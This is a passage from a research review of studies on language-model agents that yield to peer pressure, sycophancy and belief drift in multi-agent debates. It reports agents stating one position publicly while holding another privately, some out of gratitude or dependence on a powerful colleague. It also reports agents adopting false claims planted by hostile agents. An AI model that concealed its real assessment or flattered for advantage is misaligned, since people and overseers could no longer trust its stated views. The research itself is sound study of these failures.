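Hearing scripted peers repeat one sentence is not much like a real debate. Ni and Zou also had three copies of each model debate freely, and looked for agents that knew the fact, answered correctly and then adopted a peer's wrong answer. Only Llama produced enough such agents to analyse (29). Their bridge score was 0.20, well above the 0.03 with scripted peers, but the two experiments also differed in their prompts and in the questions on which agents gave in.

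### Hiding the agent's first answer

The agent's correct first answer, "Madrid", was still in its context when the peers spoke, so the bridge, Spain, might have come from that word. To test this, Ni and Zou replaced the first answer with "(answer submitted)". In another version, the agent heard the peers before giving any answer.

| Model | Gave in: first answer visible | Hidden | No first answer | Bridge score: visible | Hidden | No first answer |
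|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 89% | 62% | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 73% | 77% | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 36% | 43% | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 71% | 60% | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.39 |

The bridge score stayed above zero in all four models, even for agents that had never answered. A model can therefore work out the bridge from the question alone while giving the majority's answer.

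The larger Qwen model and Gemma also resisted the peers more often when they could see their first answer, though the effect was much smaller than in Qwen3.5-4B. Only Llama gave in less often when its first answer was hidden. The table's scores for the two conditions come from different sets of questions, because each score covers only the agents that gave in under that condition. On questions where the agent gave in under both conditions, hiding the first answer lowered the score by 0.44 in Qwen3.5-4B and raised it by 0.23 in Llama.

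Llama's result resembles Armstrong's finding that the same Llama model's earlier answer usually pushed its next one in the opposite direction. The tasks are too different to say that the cause is the same. But in both studies, which way an agent's own words moved it depended on the model.

### Why a retained premise is not a retained belief

An agent that still represents Spain while answering "Rome" may think the answer is Madrid, or it may represent Spain only because the question mentions the Sagrada Familia. Anyone who understands the question is likely to think of Spain, even someone the peers have just persuaded. Ni and Zou therefore use "dissent" for a premise that the agent represents, not for a belief.

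Agents that gave in also represented the bridge behind the peers' answer, with scores of 0.40 in Qwen3.5-4B, 0.16 in Qwen3.6-27B and 0.21 in Gemma. This does not show that they had accepted the peers' reasoning either, because the scores may reflect only an association between words. The peers' wrong answer fits many possible bridges except on questions about capitals, where it points to a single country, and almost no agents gave in on those questions.

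A missing bridge is also poor evidence that the agent has changed its mind. When a coordinator ordered agents to give the wrong answer whatever they believed, nearly all obeyed. Their bridge score fell to 0.25 in Qwen3.5-4B and to between 0.00 and 0.04 in the other models, although no one had tried to persuade them. An agent that only has to repeat an answer doesn't need to work out its own. Llama's low score after it gave in could have the same explanation.

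Editing the activations gives somewhat better evidence. In agents that had given in, Ni and Zou strengthened the pattern for the original bridge and checked whether the original answer became the most likely one. It did in 41% of cases in Qwen3.5-4B, compared with 8% when they strengthened an unrelated bridge. For Qwen3.6-27B the figures were 19% and 9%, a difference that could be due to chance. The edit had no effect in Gemma or Llama. They picked the most effective strength after seeing the results, so the figures for the Qwen models may be too high, but the results still suggest that some Qwen agents could still use the premise to reach their original answer.

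Ni and Zou also tested whether these readings could improve a group's decisions. In the free debates, they used the lens to find the answer that each agent's activations ranked highest, and counted it as that agent's vote. In the first round after the agents had seen one another's answers, these hidden votes were slightly less accurate than the stated ones in every model, for example 71% against 76% in Qwen3.5-4B. The hidden votes were more accurate only in the later rounds of Qwen3.6-27B's debates, when many of its agents switched to answers that no peer had given. The researchers could not identify why they switched.

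Ni and Zou suggest that the Qwen agents' behavior resembles what Kelman called compliance, which is public agreement without private acceptance. The measurements inside the model are consistent with this, but nobody asked these agents for a private answer.

### Why one round cannot show a gradual change

A test with one round of pressure ends when the agent concedes. Ni and Zou took their reading just before the concession, when the only answer of the agent's own in its context was the original, correct one. Their main experiment therefore measures the effects of the peers' words and the agent's first answer, but not the effect of the concession, which came after the reading.

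When the researchers continued the experiment with Qwen3.5-4B, the bridge score among 49 agents that gave in every time fell from 0.86 in the first round of pressure to 0.54 in the third. This drop might reflect gradual internalization, but the peers also repeated their claim in every round, which could lower the score even if the agent's concessions had no effect. The researchers also changed the format, replacing earlier rounds with one-line summaries by the moderator, because agents shown full transcripts had started answering "correct" or "identical". Removing the agent's concessions from those summaries while keeping the peers' claims would help separate the effect of conceding from the effect of hearing the claim repeated.

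Longer conversations can change a model's activations much more. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found a direction in Gemma 3 27B that separated true from false answers to simple factual questions. They then replayed a conversation in which the model praises the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. After a few turns, false answers about the topic scored as more "factual" than true ones, while general science questions were largely unaffected. The model's stated answers also changed, from 78% correct on the questions about chakras with no prior conversation to none correct afterwards.

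Another model, not Gemma, had written that conversation. The researchers found much the same change when they held a similar conversation with Gemma itself about whether it was conscious. A model's activations can therefore change over several turns even if it did not write the words in its turns. The changes were much weaker when the model's turn contained an obviously fictional story, so it seems to matter whether the text presents a claim as the model's own position or as fiction.

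Lampinen and colleagues also replayed an argument between two copies of a language model, one insisting that they were conscious and the other denying it. The activations swung back and forth depending on whose turn it was. The researchers conclude that the changes reflect the role the model is playing rather than a deeper change in what it knows or believes. If an agent's activations swing similarly, they might match support for the promotion while the agent is speaking to the committee and match rejection as soon as the prompt asks for its confidential view.

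## Studies that record a public and a private answer at every turn

If repeated accommodation gradually changed an agent's private stance, the gap between its public and private answers would tend to narrow as its public statements accumulated. To test this, a study must put pressure on the agent over several rounds and ask for its private answer in each one. Several studies from 2026 come close to that design, but their results differ. In some, agents give way in public but mostly keep their own view in private, while in another, agents adopt a false answer in private but seldom say so in public.

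### Ten models in five-round debates

The promotion debate is one of three scenarios in the study by Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues. The others are about whether to submit a scientific manuscript before all its experiments are finished, and whether a coalition of environmental groups should endorse a climate bill with weak enforcement. In each scenario, one agent's role gives it reasons to resist what a more powerful colleague wants.

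Every scenario had five versions. The baseline gave only the roles and the decision. Two versions made agreeing advantageous for the first agent, either because the colleague had once done it a favour or because it would depend on the colleague in future. In the manuscript scenario, for example, the senior coauthor would soon lead the committee deciding on the agent's tenure. The other two versions added background that supported the agent's own role, such as a memory of sponsored candidates who had later struggled. With ten models and five repeats of each version, there were 750 debates.

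The agent's public and private stances differed on 2.8% of turns at baseline and 39.9% when agreement was advantageous. They differed on only 0.5% of turns when the added background supported the agent's role, so extra text in the prompt does not explain the increase. In the debates where the agent was under pressure, the more powerful colleague had no comparable reason to give way, and its stances differed on 0.6% of turns.

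The agents' public and private explanations also diverged. The researchers removed the stated decisions and used a text classifier to compare the remaining text. It judged 19.4% of the pairs contradictory under pressure, compared with 2.1% at baseline.

The gap was much smaller when the agents rated 15 statements from -2 to +2, such as whether the candidate was ready for the next level. Pressure raised the share of ratings that differed between the public and private surveys from 35.8% to 53.9%, but only 6.6% fell on opposite sides of neutral. Much of the 40% divergence may therefore come from agents that had mixed views but had to choose between two decisions.

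### Private agreement behind a low divergence

Divergence shows whether an agent's public and private answers differ, but not whether either has changed. To measure change, Ghaffarizadeh et al. also counted how often the agent agreed with its colleague's public position. The table gives the results when the agent expected to depend on the colleague in future.

| Model | Agreed in public | Agreed in private | Divergence |
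|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 33% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 7% | 91% |
| GLM-5 | 79% | 25% | 53% |
| Grok 4 | 77% | 7% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36% | 27% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 33% | 33% | 0% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 33% | 27% | 9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 33% | 21% | 12% |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 33% | 25% | 8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 11% | 27% | 21% |

At baseline, GPT-5.4 never agreed with its colleague in public or in private, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so on about 1% of turns in each. Outside the baseline, Claude agreed in private on 27% of turns, nearly as often as GPT-5.4. The researchers describe Claude as one of the "comparatively divergence-free models", but its low divergence does not show independence, because its public and private answers tended to change together. Flash-Lite had no divergence at all, yet it agreed with its colleague on a third of turns in both channels.

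The repeated figure of 33% is probably not a coincidence. Each percentage covers 75 turns, 25 from each of three scenarios, so a model that privately agreed at every turn in one scenario and never in the other two would score exactly a third. This explanation is a guess, because the published table pools the scenarios. If it is right, private agreement depended more on the scenario than the averages suggest.

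DeepSeek V3.2 agreed more often in private than in public. In a manuscript debate, it wrote privately that, given the senior coauthor's influence on tenure decisions, "my actual view is to delay". Similarly, in a promotion debate, Grok 4 stressed formal criteria in public but then wrote that "privately I support the promotion out of gratitude" for the sponsor's earlier help.

These replies show why private agreement in this study cannot be attributed to what the agent said publicly. The favour or the expected dependence is still in the prompt when the agent answers in confidence. In the first round, the agent also answers privately before it has said anything publicly, so any private agreement at that point must have another cause.

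### Whether the gap closes over five rounds

Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues report the divergence between public and private answers in each round. Under pressure, it often approached 100% in GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4 and stayed there through the later rounds. Divergence started high and kept rising in the climate scenario. It started lower in the manuscript scenario and peaked in the middle rounds, and it was weakest in the promotion scenario.

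The persistent gap between public and private answers limits how much these agents' own statements could have changed their private answers. When Gemini 3.1 Pro expected to depend on the colleague, it privately agreed on only 5 of its 75 turns. Those turns come from 15 debates, so the last round had 15 private answers. Even if all five private agreements came in that round, Gemini still privately disagreed in ten of the 15 debates, after publicly agreeing on nearly every earlier turn.

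The gap between public and private answers widened and then partly narrowed in several other models: Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-5, Qwen 3.5 and GPT-OSS-120B. Gradual internalization would narrow the gap, but so would the agent returning to its original position in public. Private agreement in each round would distinguish the two, but the researchers report only a total for all five rounds.

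They describe a few debates in full, chosen to illustrate different patterns. In one, DeepSeek V3.2 publicly endorsed the climate bill five times and privately opposed it five times. In the promotion debate quoted at the start, Flash-Lite opposed the promotion in round one and publicly supported it from round two onwards. It still opposed the promotion in its last private answer, when its context contained three of its own endorsements and one refusal.

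GPT-OSS-120B behaved less predictably in a debate about the manuscript. It recommended delay in round one, immediate submission in round two, and delay again in rounds three and four, giving the same answer in public and in private each time. In round five it still recommended delay in public but switched to immediate submission in private. Its private answer thus moved away from the position it had taken publicly in three of the four earlier rounds.

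An agent can keep its reservations even when its role is to advocate something. Claude Opus 4.6, playing the chair of the environmental coalition, argued for the climate bill for three rounds and then admitted privately that its compromise was "weaker than I've made it sound publicly".

However, the design also gave the agent a reason to keep its private answers the same. In the promotion scenario, the role description states that the agent is not fully convinced by the candidate and would be inclined to wait if only the documented evidence counted. The agent rereads this before every private answer. The effect of an agent's own public statements might be too weak to overcome this reminder but still matter for an agent whose prompt does not specify its opinion. Five rounds is also short compared with many agents' working records.

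### Public conformity with assigned opinions

Writing the private opinion into the prompt is a more serious problem in *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026). The study is about pluralistic ignorance, in which most people privately reject a norm but follow it because each thinks the others accept it. Each of its 100 scenarios had 20 agents discuss a policy, such as a return to the office five days a week. In the prompts, YS told 16 agents that they privately opposed the policy and the other four that they supported it.

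The agents first answered a confidential question about what they truly thought. They then held two rounds of discussion, with eight randomly chosen speakers in each. Across eight models, between 64% and 94% of the opponents who spoke conformed in public. When YS removed the instruction to fit in and the statement that others seemed to support the policy, the range fell to 52% to 92%, though conformity rose for one model, DeepSeek V4 Pro.

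YS concludes that the interaction itself produces the conformity, without needing instructions. That may go too far, because the prompt seems to have still included an account of who backed the policy, and the scenario writers were told to make dissent socially risky. The scoring, which looked for words such as "oppose" and "concerns", also calls for caution because it counted any statement that wasn't negative on balance as conforming, including neutral remarks. On a sample of scenarios, however, human raters found even more conformity than the keyword method did.

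The study cannot detect internalization, whatever the right figure for public conformity, because the prompt supplied the private opinions and the confidential question about them came before the discussion. YS asked three of the models another private question afterwards, but it was about the rest of the group, not their own view of the policy. Their average estimates of the share who opposed the policy ranged from 42% to 66%, below the true share of 80%.

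Asking the agents privately would also have been useful in another part of the experiment, where an agent spoke openly against the policy after the discussion and wondered whether it was alone. In most models, few other agents joined it. In Kimi-K2.7, opposition rose by no more than 30 percentage points in any of the 100 scenarios, even when the dissenter reported an anonymous poll in which 80% of the group opposed the policy. The agents might have been sticking to their own earlier statements or still deferring to the authority behind the policy.

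In *Phantom Consensus* (Sheshanarayana, Pal and colleagues, 2026), each agent in a group of four first decided on its own whether to approve a case, block it or send it for review. The agents then read vague comments that hinted at a wrong answer, and decided again in public. Accuracy fell from 77% to 29% for Qwen-2.5-7B and from 79% to 66% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

When the agents instead saw what the others had decided individually, Llama 3.1 8B recovered 62% of the lost answers and Mistral Small 24B recovered all of them. This suggests that the comments worked largely by giving a false picture of the group. But Sheshanarayana and colleagues recorded the private decision only once, before the comments, so their results also don't show whether the public decision affected a later private one.

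### When both answers move in the same round

Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, measure private answers in every round and estimate a rate they call internalization. They look at rounds in which an agent's last private answer differed from the majority answer among the statements it could see. If the agent then publicly states the majority's answer, they count this as withholding dissent. If its private answer in the same round also matches the majority's, they count it as internalization as well.

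The two answers come from separate calls with the same input, and the agent does not see its new public answer when it gives the private one. The new public answer therefore cannot have caused the new private answer. Mansuri and colleagues acknowledge that the rate measures agreement within a round, not whether an agent states an answer and later adopts it. Under these definitions, an agent that the others have genuinely persuaded would also count as both withholding dissent and internalizing.

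The rate is still useful for showing why private change matters to a group. In their mathematical model, discussion can rescue a group that starts out mostly wrong only if the share of dissent that agents withhold stays below a critical value:

critical withholding rate = γ / (γ + a)

Here a is the internalization rate, and γ is the net correction rate, which is the rate at which agents that see dissent switch from a wrong answer to the right one, minus the rate at which they switch the other way. With invented values of 0.2 for both, the group can recover as long as agents withhold less than half of their dissent. If a rises to 0.6, the limit on withheld dissent falls to a quarter. If a is zero and γ is positive, the limit is 100%. Members of the correct minority then keep the right answer in private even when they give way in public, so the minority can grow as long as they sometimes voice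 it.

In their tests with nine models, those that reasoned before answering withheld less dissent but internalized the majority's view more often. Switching reasoning off in the same models lowered internalization but did not consistently change how much dissent they withheld. A reasoning agent that agrees with the majority in public is therefore more likely to agree in private too than one that does not reason. This contrasts with Soffer and colleagues' finding that reasoning before facing a unanimous group helped models keep their own views.

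### Pressure to agree and reasons to agree

Agents may agree because disagreeing could have bad consequences for them or because the others seem to know something. The fruit-vote experiment by Bito and colleagues varied these two influences separately. The researchers added names to the ballots, announced a later evaluation, and told the models that they would keep working with the other participants. This normative pressure raised conformity in four of the six models. Llama 3.1 70B already conformed every time when its vote was public, so its conformity could not increase.

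To test informational influence, the researchers told the models that the other participants had seen the room and noted its wall colour and lighting. This raised conformity in five of the six models compared with a plain secret ballot. A secret vote is close to a private answer because the other participants never learn it. Information can therefore change what an agent does even when the others can't see it, whereas there is less reason to expect normative pressure to do so.

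The results also suggest that models differ in which social cues they respond to. GPT-5.1 did not respond to the names on the ballots but responded strongly to the evaluation. Bito and colleagues examined activations only in Llama 3.1 70B, where naming the voters and giving the peers better information changed the early layers' activations in different directions.

Each model voted only once, and its preference came from the prompt, so the experiment does not test whether repeated conformity changes a model's own opinion.

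### A false answer that agents seldom voice

Huang and colleagues ran longer discussions in which the ordinary agents' prompts gave them a personality but no opinion on the question. Ten agents discussed one factual question for 16 rounds, and up to three of them kept asserting the same false answer. The researchers used six models and 143 questions, and kept only questions to which a test model rarely gave the false answer on its own.

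Without a hostile agent, 0.6% of the ordinary agents ended with the false answer. One hostile agent raised this to 44.8%, and three raised it to 60.5%. On one set of questions, Tencent's HY3 and GPT-OSS-120B both answered 85% correctly beforehand. With three hostile agents present, HY3 gave up 25% of those correct answers and GPT-OSS-120B gave up 80%.

With three hostile agents, the ordinary agents gave the false answer in private on 51.6% of their turns after hearing the claim, but endorsed it in public on only 19.7%. This reverses the pattern in the promotion debate. Agents that still gave the true answer in private almost never endorsed the false one (2.3% of their turns), so compliance in the usual sense was rare. When an agent's private answer was false, its public message took one of several forms:

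| Public message | Share of turns with a false private answer |
|---|---|
| Ignored the claim or changed the subject | 36.6% |
| Endorsed the claim | 34.3% |
| Hedged | 21.2% |
| Rejected the claim | 7.4% |
| Had no real occasion to respond | 0.5% |

One question was where the painter Jan van de Cappelle was born. The correct answer is Amsterdam, but the hostile agents said Orchies. Before the second round, an agent called Grace answered Orchies in private. In the chat, it remarked on how many of the others had come across Amsterdam and asked about the discrepancy. Afterwards it answered Orchies again, adding that many sources incorrectly gave Amsterdam.

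One possible explanation is timing. The researchers asked for private answers between rounds, so an agent might have spoken while it still held the true answer and changed its mind before the next question. To rule this out, they compared the first speaker's message in each round with its private answer just before, and the last speaker's message with its private answer just after, so that no other message came between the two. The agents still hedged on or ignored the claim in 54% to 56% of the turns where their private answer was false, compared with 57.8% overall.

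The low rate of public endorsement may also come partly from labelling, because another model classified the messages and, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge, it could miss implicit endorsements. A free conversation does not require agents to state an answer either. But agents with the true answer rejected the claim in 61.9% of their turns, so the format did not prevent them from taking a position.

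### Does the concession come before the switch?

Publicly endorsing a false claim might lead an agent to adopt it in private. Huang and colleagues looked at agents that held the true answer before a round and saw the false claim during it. After the round, 39.7% of those that had endorsed the claim gave the false answer in private, compared with 2.3% of those that had corrected it. Agents that hedged or stayed silent were in between.

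Other speakers seem to have persuaded some of these agents before they endorsed anything. Among the endorsing agents, 45.5% held the false answer afterwards if all three hostile agents had spoken before them in the round, compared with 24.0% if none had. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison with only the first speakers of each round, for whom any public concession came before the private switch, and got the 27.8% and 1.8% reported at the beginning.

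This does not show that endorsing the false answer in the chat caused the private switch, since these agents may already have been closer to switching. Private answers were generated with a setting that makes the model nearly always pick its most probable words, while chat messages included some randomness. An agent that only slightly favoured the true answer would therefore give it consistently in private but might occasionally endorse the false one in the chat.

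A concession could also have an indirect effect by changing how other agents reply. The hostile agents were instructed to push back when someone doubted their claim and to reinforce anyone who supported it. An agent that endorsed the claim at the start of a round could therefore get encouragement for the rest of the round, while one that corrected it got objections. The first-speaker comparison includes the effect of those replies.

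The researchers ran another check that comes closer to testing the own-statement effect. They replaced the label "You" on each agent's past messages in the saved transcripts with an anonymous agent number, then asked the agents for their own view. With the anonymous labels, 53.9% of the agents gave the false answer at the end, compared with 53.1% with the original ones. The difference between agents that had endorsed the claim and those that had corrected it persisted.

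So the false answers did not depend on the agents seeing which words were theirs. In the planted-answer experiments, by contrast, calling an answer the model's own made GPT-4o much more likely to adopt it. But the endorsements stayed in the transcript under another label and could still have influenced the agent as text. Blanking them out would have tested this.

Concessions by agents that still held the true answer were too rare to explain most of the false private answers. Across the timing comparisons, such agents endorsed the claim on 2.3% to 2.8% of their turns, or about 25 of every 1,000 turns on which the first speaker held the true answer. If 27.8% of those endorsements were followed by a switch, there would be about seven switches, and the endorsements may not have caused all of them.

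The timing also suggests that other speakers caused the change. Five of the six models reached half of their final rate of false answers within one round, and about 80% of the total change came by round four. The rates then levelled off, although the agents kept talking for 12 more rounds. If the agents' own statements had slowly changed their answers, the rise would have lasted longer, though each agent could see only the last five rounds. The exception was GPT-OSS-120B, which had the lowest rate after one round, at 23%, and climbed to 76%.

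Agents also switched to the false answer more often when others already had. In a given round, an agent had a 9% chance of adopting it if no other ordinary agent held it and a 66% chance if at least five did. Part of this difference could be because some questions were harder for every agent, but it is also consistent with ordinary agents passing the false answer on to one another.

### Is this minority influence?

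Huang and colleagues compare their result with research on minorities in human groups, citing Serge Moscovici's 1980 theory and Wendy Wood and colleagues' 1994 review of experiments. In this research, minorities change people's private judgments more than their public behaviour. Moscovici explained that people facing a majority compare themselves with the others, whereas a persistent minority makes them think about the issue. They may come to agree with the minority but avoid openly taking its side.

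The outcome looks similar because the three hostile agents, a minority of the ten, changed private answers far more than public ones. But other results from the same study make the explanation less convincing.

When a single hostile agent talked to a single ordinary agent, so that neither was in the minority, the ordinary agent ended with the false answer 45.6% of the time. In groups of ten with one hostile agent, the rate on the same questions was 39.3%, and the difference could be due to chance. Being outnumbered nine to one therefore made little difference to the hostile agent's influence on average. But the effect varied by model. In the larger group, GPT-OSS-120B ended with the false answer less often and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so more often.

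When the researchers asked what the discussion had concluded, 92.4% of the agents that personally held the false answer said the group had settled on that answer. These agents apparently thought they agreed with the group. In this they also differ from people who privately side with a minority, who usually know that it is a minority.

A simpler explanation is that the agents treated a repeated, confident claim as information. Hu and Qu's experiment showed that lines of text attributed to no speaker can overturn a model's correct answer, and informational influence requires neither a majority nor a minority. This would account for the private change but would not by itself explain why the agents were so reluctant to voice the new answer, which the study does not firmly explain either.

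### Why the results differ

The three studies with the clearest contrast between public and private answers differ in several ways at once.

| Study | Where the agent's own view came from | Source of pressure | How the agent spoke in public | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues | A role description, repeated in every prompt | A colleague with power over the agent | Had to choose one of two decisions | More agreement in public than in private in most models |
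| YS | An opinion written into the prompt | Apparent consensus behind an official policy | Free discussion, with neutral remarks counted as conforming | High public conformity, with no later private answer on the policy |
| Huang and colleagues | The model's knowledge | Repeated factual claims | Free discussion, with neutral remarks not counted as endorsing | More false answers in private than in public |

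Differences in the kind of pressure probably explain much of the disagreement. A sponsor's power over an agent's career is a reason to support the candidate in public, but it isn't evidence that the candidate is ready. A claim about where a painter was born is directly relevant to the question the agent answers in private. Bito and colleagues' distinction between normative and informational conformity therefore predicts a public shift in the first case and a private shift in the second. This distinction also fits Kelman's contrast between a powerful speaker and a credible one.

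The source of the original view may matter just as much. An agent whose prompt restates its opinion before every private answer is unlikely to lose that opinion. The agents in the factual discussions had only what the model had learned in training, and no text restated it unless someone in the discussion brought it up. This may be why their private answers changed so easily.

Some of the contrast comes from how the studies count vague remarks. Such a remark about a disputed claim would count as conformity in the study by YS but not as endorsement in the study by Huang and colleagues. The rates Huang and colleagues report imply that agents openly rejected the false claim on roughly a third of their turns. If every other turn counted as conformity, the public rate would be about two-thirds instead of 19.7% and would exceed the private rate of 51.6%.

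The choice of models is less likely to be the main reason, because GPT-OSS-120B was tested in all three studies and looked fairly independent in one setting but very easily led in another. When it would depend on a colleague, it agreed with that colleague in 33% of its public answers and 21% of its private ones. It conformed in 92% of cases when the prompt gave it an unpopular opinion. In the factual discussions with three hostile agents, about three-quarters of its private answers ended up false.

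In Ni and Zou's experiments, scripted peers made factual claims, yet agents that yielded to them often still represented the fact behind their original answer. A factual claim can therefore change an agent's answer without removing everything that supported the old one.

Researchers could separate these explanations by keeping the questions and public format the same and varying only whether the other party offers a reward for agreement or evidence for its claim. They could then blank out the agent's concessions before asking the private question. None of these studies did both. A sponsor in an ordinary workplace would probably apply both kinds of pressure, by having power over the agent and giving it reasons why the candidate is ready.

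## Drift over long conversations and after the pressure ends

In the 16-round factual discussions, about 80% of the change in the agents' private answers came in the first four rounds. Many agents read far more text than those discussions contained, and their answers might keep changing as they read. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen et al., 2025) compared what models said and did before and after ten rounds of argument or up to 80,000 words of reading.

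### Arguing, reading and researching

The researchers asked a model a question, gave it a task that filled its context with text, and then asked the question again. The model answered either by choosing between a supporting and an opposing statement or by rating its agreement from 0 to 100. They also had it choose actions or software tools that implied a position. Picking a vegan restaurant, for example, would count as support for veganism.

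In the argument tasks, two models from different families discussed either moral dilemmas or requests that one of them would accept and the other would refuse as unsafe. Each model tried to convince the other in a debate, while only one did so in the persuasion task, using a set technique such as supplying facts or appealing to empathy.

Nobody tried to persuade the model in the other two tasks. It either read long political texts, such as *The Conservative Mind* or *Development as Freedom*, or researched political and historical figures online. Before and after each task, it answered political survey questions on subjects such as gun control and abortion.

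| Stated answers that changed | Debate | Persuasion with facts | Reading | Online research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 72.7% | 13.5% | 1.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 27.2% | 18.4% | 10.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 37.8% | 12.2% | 10.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 24.4% | 6.7% | 5.3% |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2% | 10.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0% | 9.5% |

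Argument changed more answers than reading did, but the two were tested on different questions. The researchers picked dilemmas and requests on which models often disagree, so some of those answers may have been easy to change. The percentages also include any answers that would have changed if the researchers had just asked again.

The models' actions and stated answers could change by different amounts. After a debate, 40% of Claude's actions implied a different position, compared with 25% of its stated answers. When GPT-5 and Claude faced two to ten rounds of persuasion, most of the change in their stated answers came early, while their actions kept changing as the conversation grew longer. An agent's stated position might therefore stabilise before its behaviour does.

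In the debates, the model's context held its own arguments, its opponent's arguments and the instruction to take a side. Geng and colleagues never removed the model's own turns, so the 54.7% for GPT-5 reflects all three influences together. No one appears to have repeated the experiment on models from 2026. *BeliefShift* (2026), a benchmark that builds on the experiment, tests whether models can distinguish evidence-based changes of view from drift caused by conversational pressure.

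### Steady drift without any statements by the model

The reading task shows that an agent's stance can drift steadily even when its own statements play no part. Geng and colleagues gave four models 5,000, 20,000 or 80,000 tokens of the same material. With conservative texts, the share of changed answers generally kept rising as the reading got longer. The models made no statements while they read, so their own words can't have caused the rise. If an agent's private answers drifted in the same way over a long debate, the pattern of drift alone would not show whether its own statements were responsible.

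With progressive texts, the models changed their answers early or not at all. They already leaned progressive on the survey, so they had less room to move in that direction.

The researchers also tested which parts of the texts mattered. After Grok 4 read conservative texts, 90% of its answers on ten selected topics changed. When the researchers blanked out the 10 to 200 sentences closest in meaning to each topic, between 83% and 90% of the answers still changed. Geng and colleagues conclude that the broad framing of a text matters more than specific information about the topic.

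Another of their tests makes this less certain. When Grok read only the ten most relevant sentences, 77% of its answers changed, and when it read the top 50, the figure was again 90%. A political book repeats its outlook many times, so either the relevant sentences or the rest of the book may be enough to change Grok's answers.

*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) examined how a model's own accumulated verdicts affect its later ones when nobody argues with it. Twelve models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, judged whether code was ready for use, a comment was appropriate or a meal was healthy. They saw each item either alone or after 5 to 50 earlier exchanges, about 90% of which had ended in the same verdict. The earlier exchanges shifted later verdicts by about five percentage points on average, and the effect was about twice as strong on items where the model was unsure.

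Fifty earlier exchanges had no more effect than five. If an agent's own statements generally work this way, their influence would appear almost at once and then stay level. But the earlier verdicts were about different items, so the agent was not repeating one position. The direction of the shift is also less clear than its size. Temkit describes it as a move towards the earlier verdicts, but under the paper's formula the negative average score would mean a move away from them.

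Models that argue for a position don't necessarily become more committed to it. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), models talked to each other and filled in a questionnaire about their stance after every turn, with the whole conversation still in their context. When the researchers told them to support or oppose a position, the Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to move towards neutral whichever side they were arguing. If arguing for a side made them favour it more, that effect was weaker than whatever moved them towards neutral, perhaps the other model's arguments.

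### How much disagreement it takes

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, measured how a model responds as more of its peers disagree. They varied the level of disagreement across separate prompts, not over a conversation. Each prompt asked Gemini 1.5 Flash a yes-or-no question, stated the model's supposed earlier answer, and gave the percentage of its ten peers who had answered the opposite.

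How often Gemini switched followed an S-shaped curve. It rarely switched when few peers disagreed, switched much more often past a certain point, and nearly always switched when almost all of them disagreed. The table shows how much disagreement it took for Gemini to switch half the time on questions about green energy. The last column averages the two before it.

| Question about | Told it had said Yes | Told it had said No | Average |
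|---|---|---|---|
| Values | 84.9% | 63.1% | 74.0% |
| Beliefs | 68.9% | 68.1% | 68.5% |
| Attitudes | 62.9% | 92.5% | 77.7% |
| Opinions | 80.1% | 61.9% | 71.0% |
| Intentions | 76.5% | 84.0% | 80.3% |

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert liken the differences between Yes and No to human biases, such as giving more weight to negative information. A simpler possibility is that Gemini already leaned towards Yes on the values questions and towards No on the attitude questions. One of the attitude questions asked whether Gemini's feelings about green energy were positive because of the financial benefits.

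Averaging the two columns roughly separates this lean from the effect of the supposed earlier answer. If the influences add up in log-odds, a lean towards Yes raises the figure in one column and lowers it in the other by the same amount, so it cancels out in the average. The average would then be 50% if the earlier answer had no influence. Gemini's averages are between 68% and 80%, which suggests that it favoured whichever answer was presented as its own. GPT-4o-mini showed no sign of this, since it switched when only about 40% to 50% of its peers disagreed. The calculation assumes that peers who say Yes are as influential as peers who say No. Leaving the earlier answer out of some prompts would have been a more direct test.

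More peers do not always add pressure. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that ten peers often influenced models no more than five did. The models readily adopted an answer close to their own but almost never a distant one, which fits the pattern in most models Wang and Koch tested. When Hu and Qu showed two small models a wrong answer without attributing it to anyone, six repetitions overturned 74.7% of correct answers, fewer than a single line did.

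### Changes that would have happened anyway

Hao and colleagues had GPT-4o agents reconsider the same first answers under three conditions. The agents changed 37% of their answers when they reconsidered alone, 47% after seeing their peers' answers, and 51% after seeing their peers' answers and reasoning.

Agents changed their answers after seeing their peers' answers in 2,436 cases, but in more than half of these (1,342) they had also changed their answers when they reconsidered alone. The researchers therefore looked at agents that had kept their answer when alone, and 29.3% of these adopted a peer's answer after seeing it. Of these 960 switches, 349 corrected an error, 295 introduced one, and the rest replaced one wrong answer with another.

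Other models were much more or much less stable. DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed only 12% of its answers when it reconsidered alone, while Qwen3-Plus changed 74%. After seeing its peers' answers, Qwen3-Plus changed only 48%. Subtracting 74% from 48% would give a negative estimate of peer influence, even though some of its stable answers did switch to its peers' answers.

*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) builds a similar baseline into its measure:

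yielding = chance of switching after the user disagrees − chance of switching after a neutral remark

After only a neutral remark, an early training version of the small model OLMo-3 7B abandoned an average of 46% of the verdicts planted in its earlier turns.

### Users who keep pushing

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user. Researchers first measured it with a single challenge, such as "Are you sure?", and now use longer conversations. *SPINE* (2026) tests models in conversations of up to 25 turns, with each new challenge based on the model's last reply.

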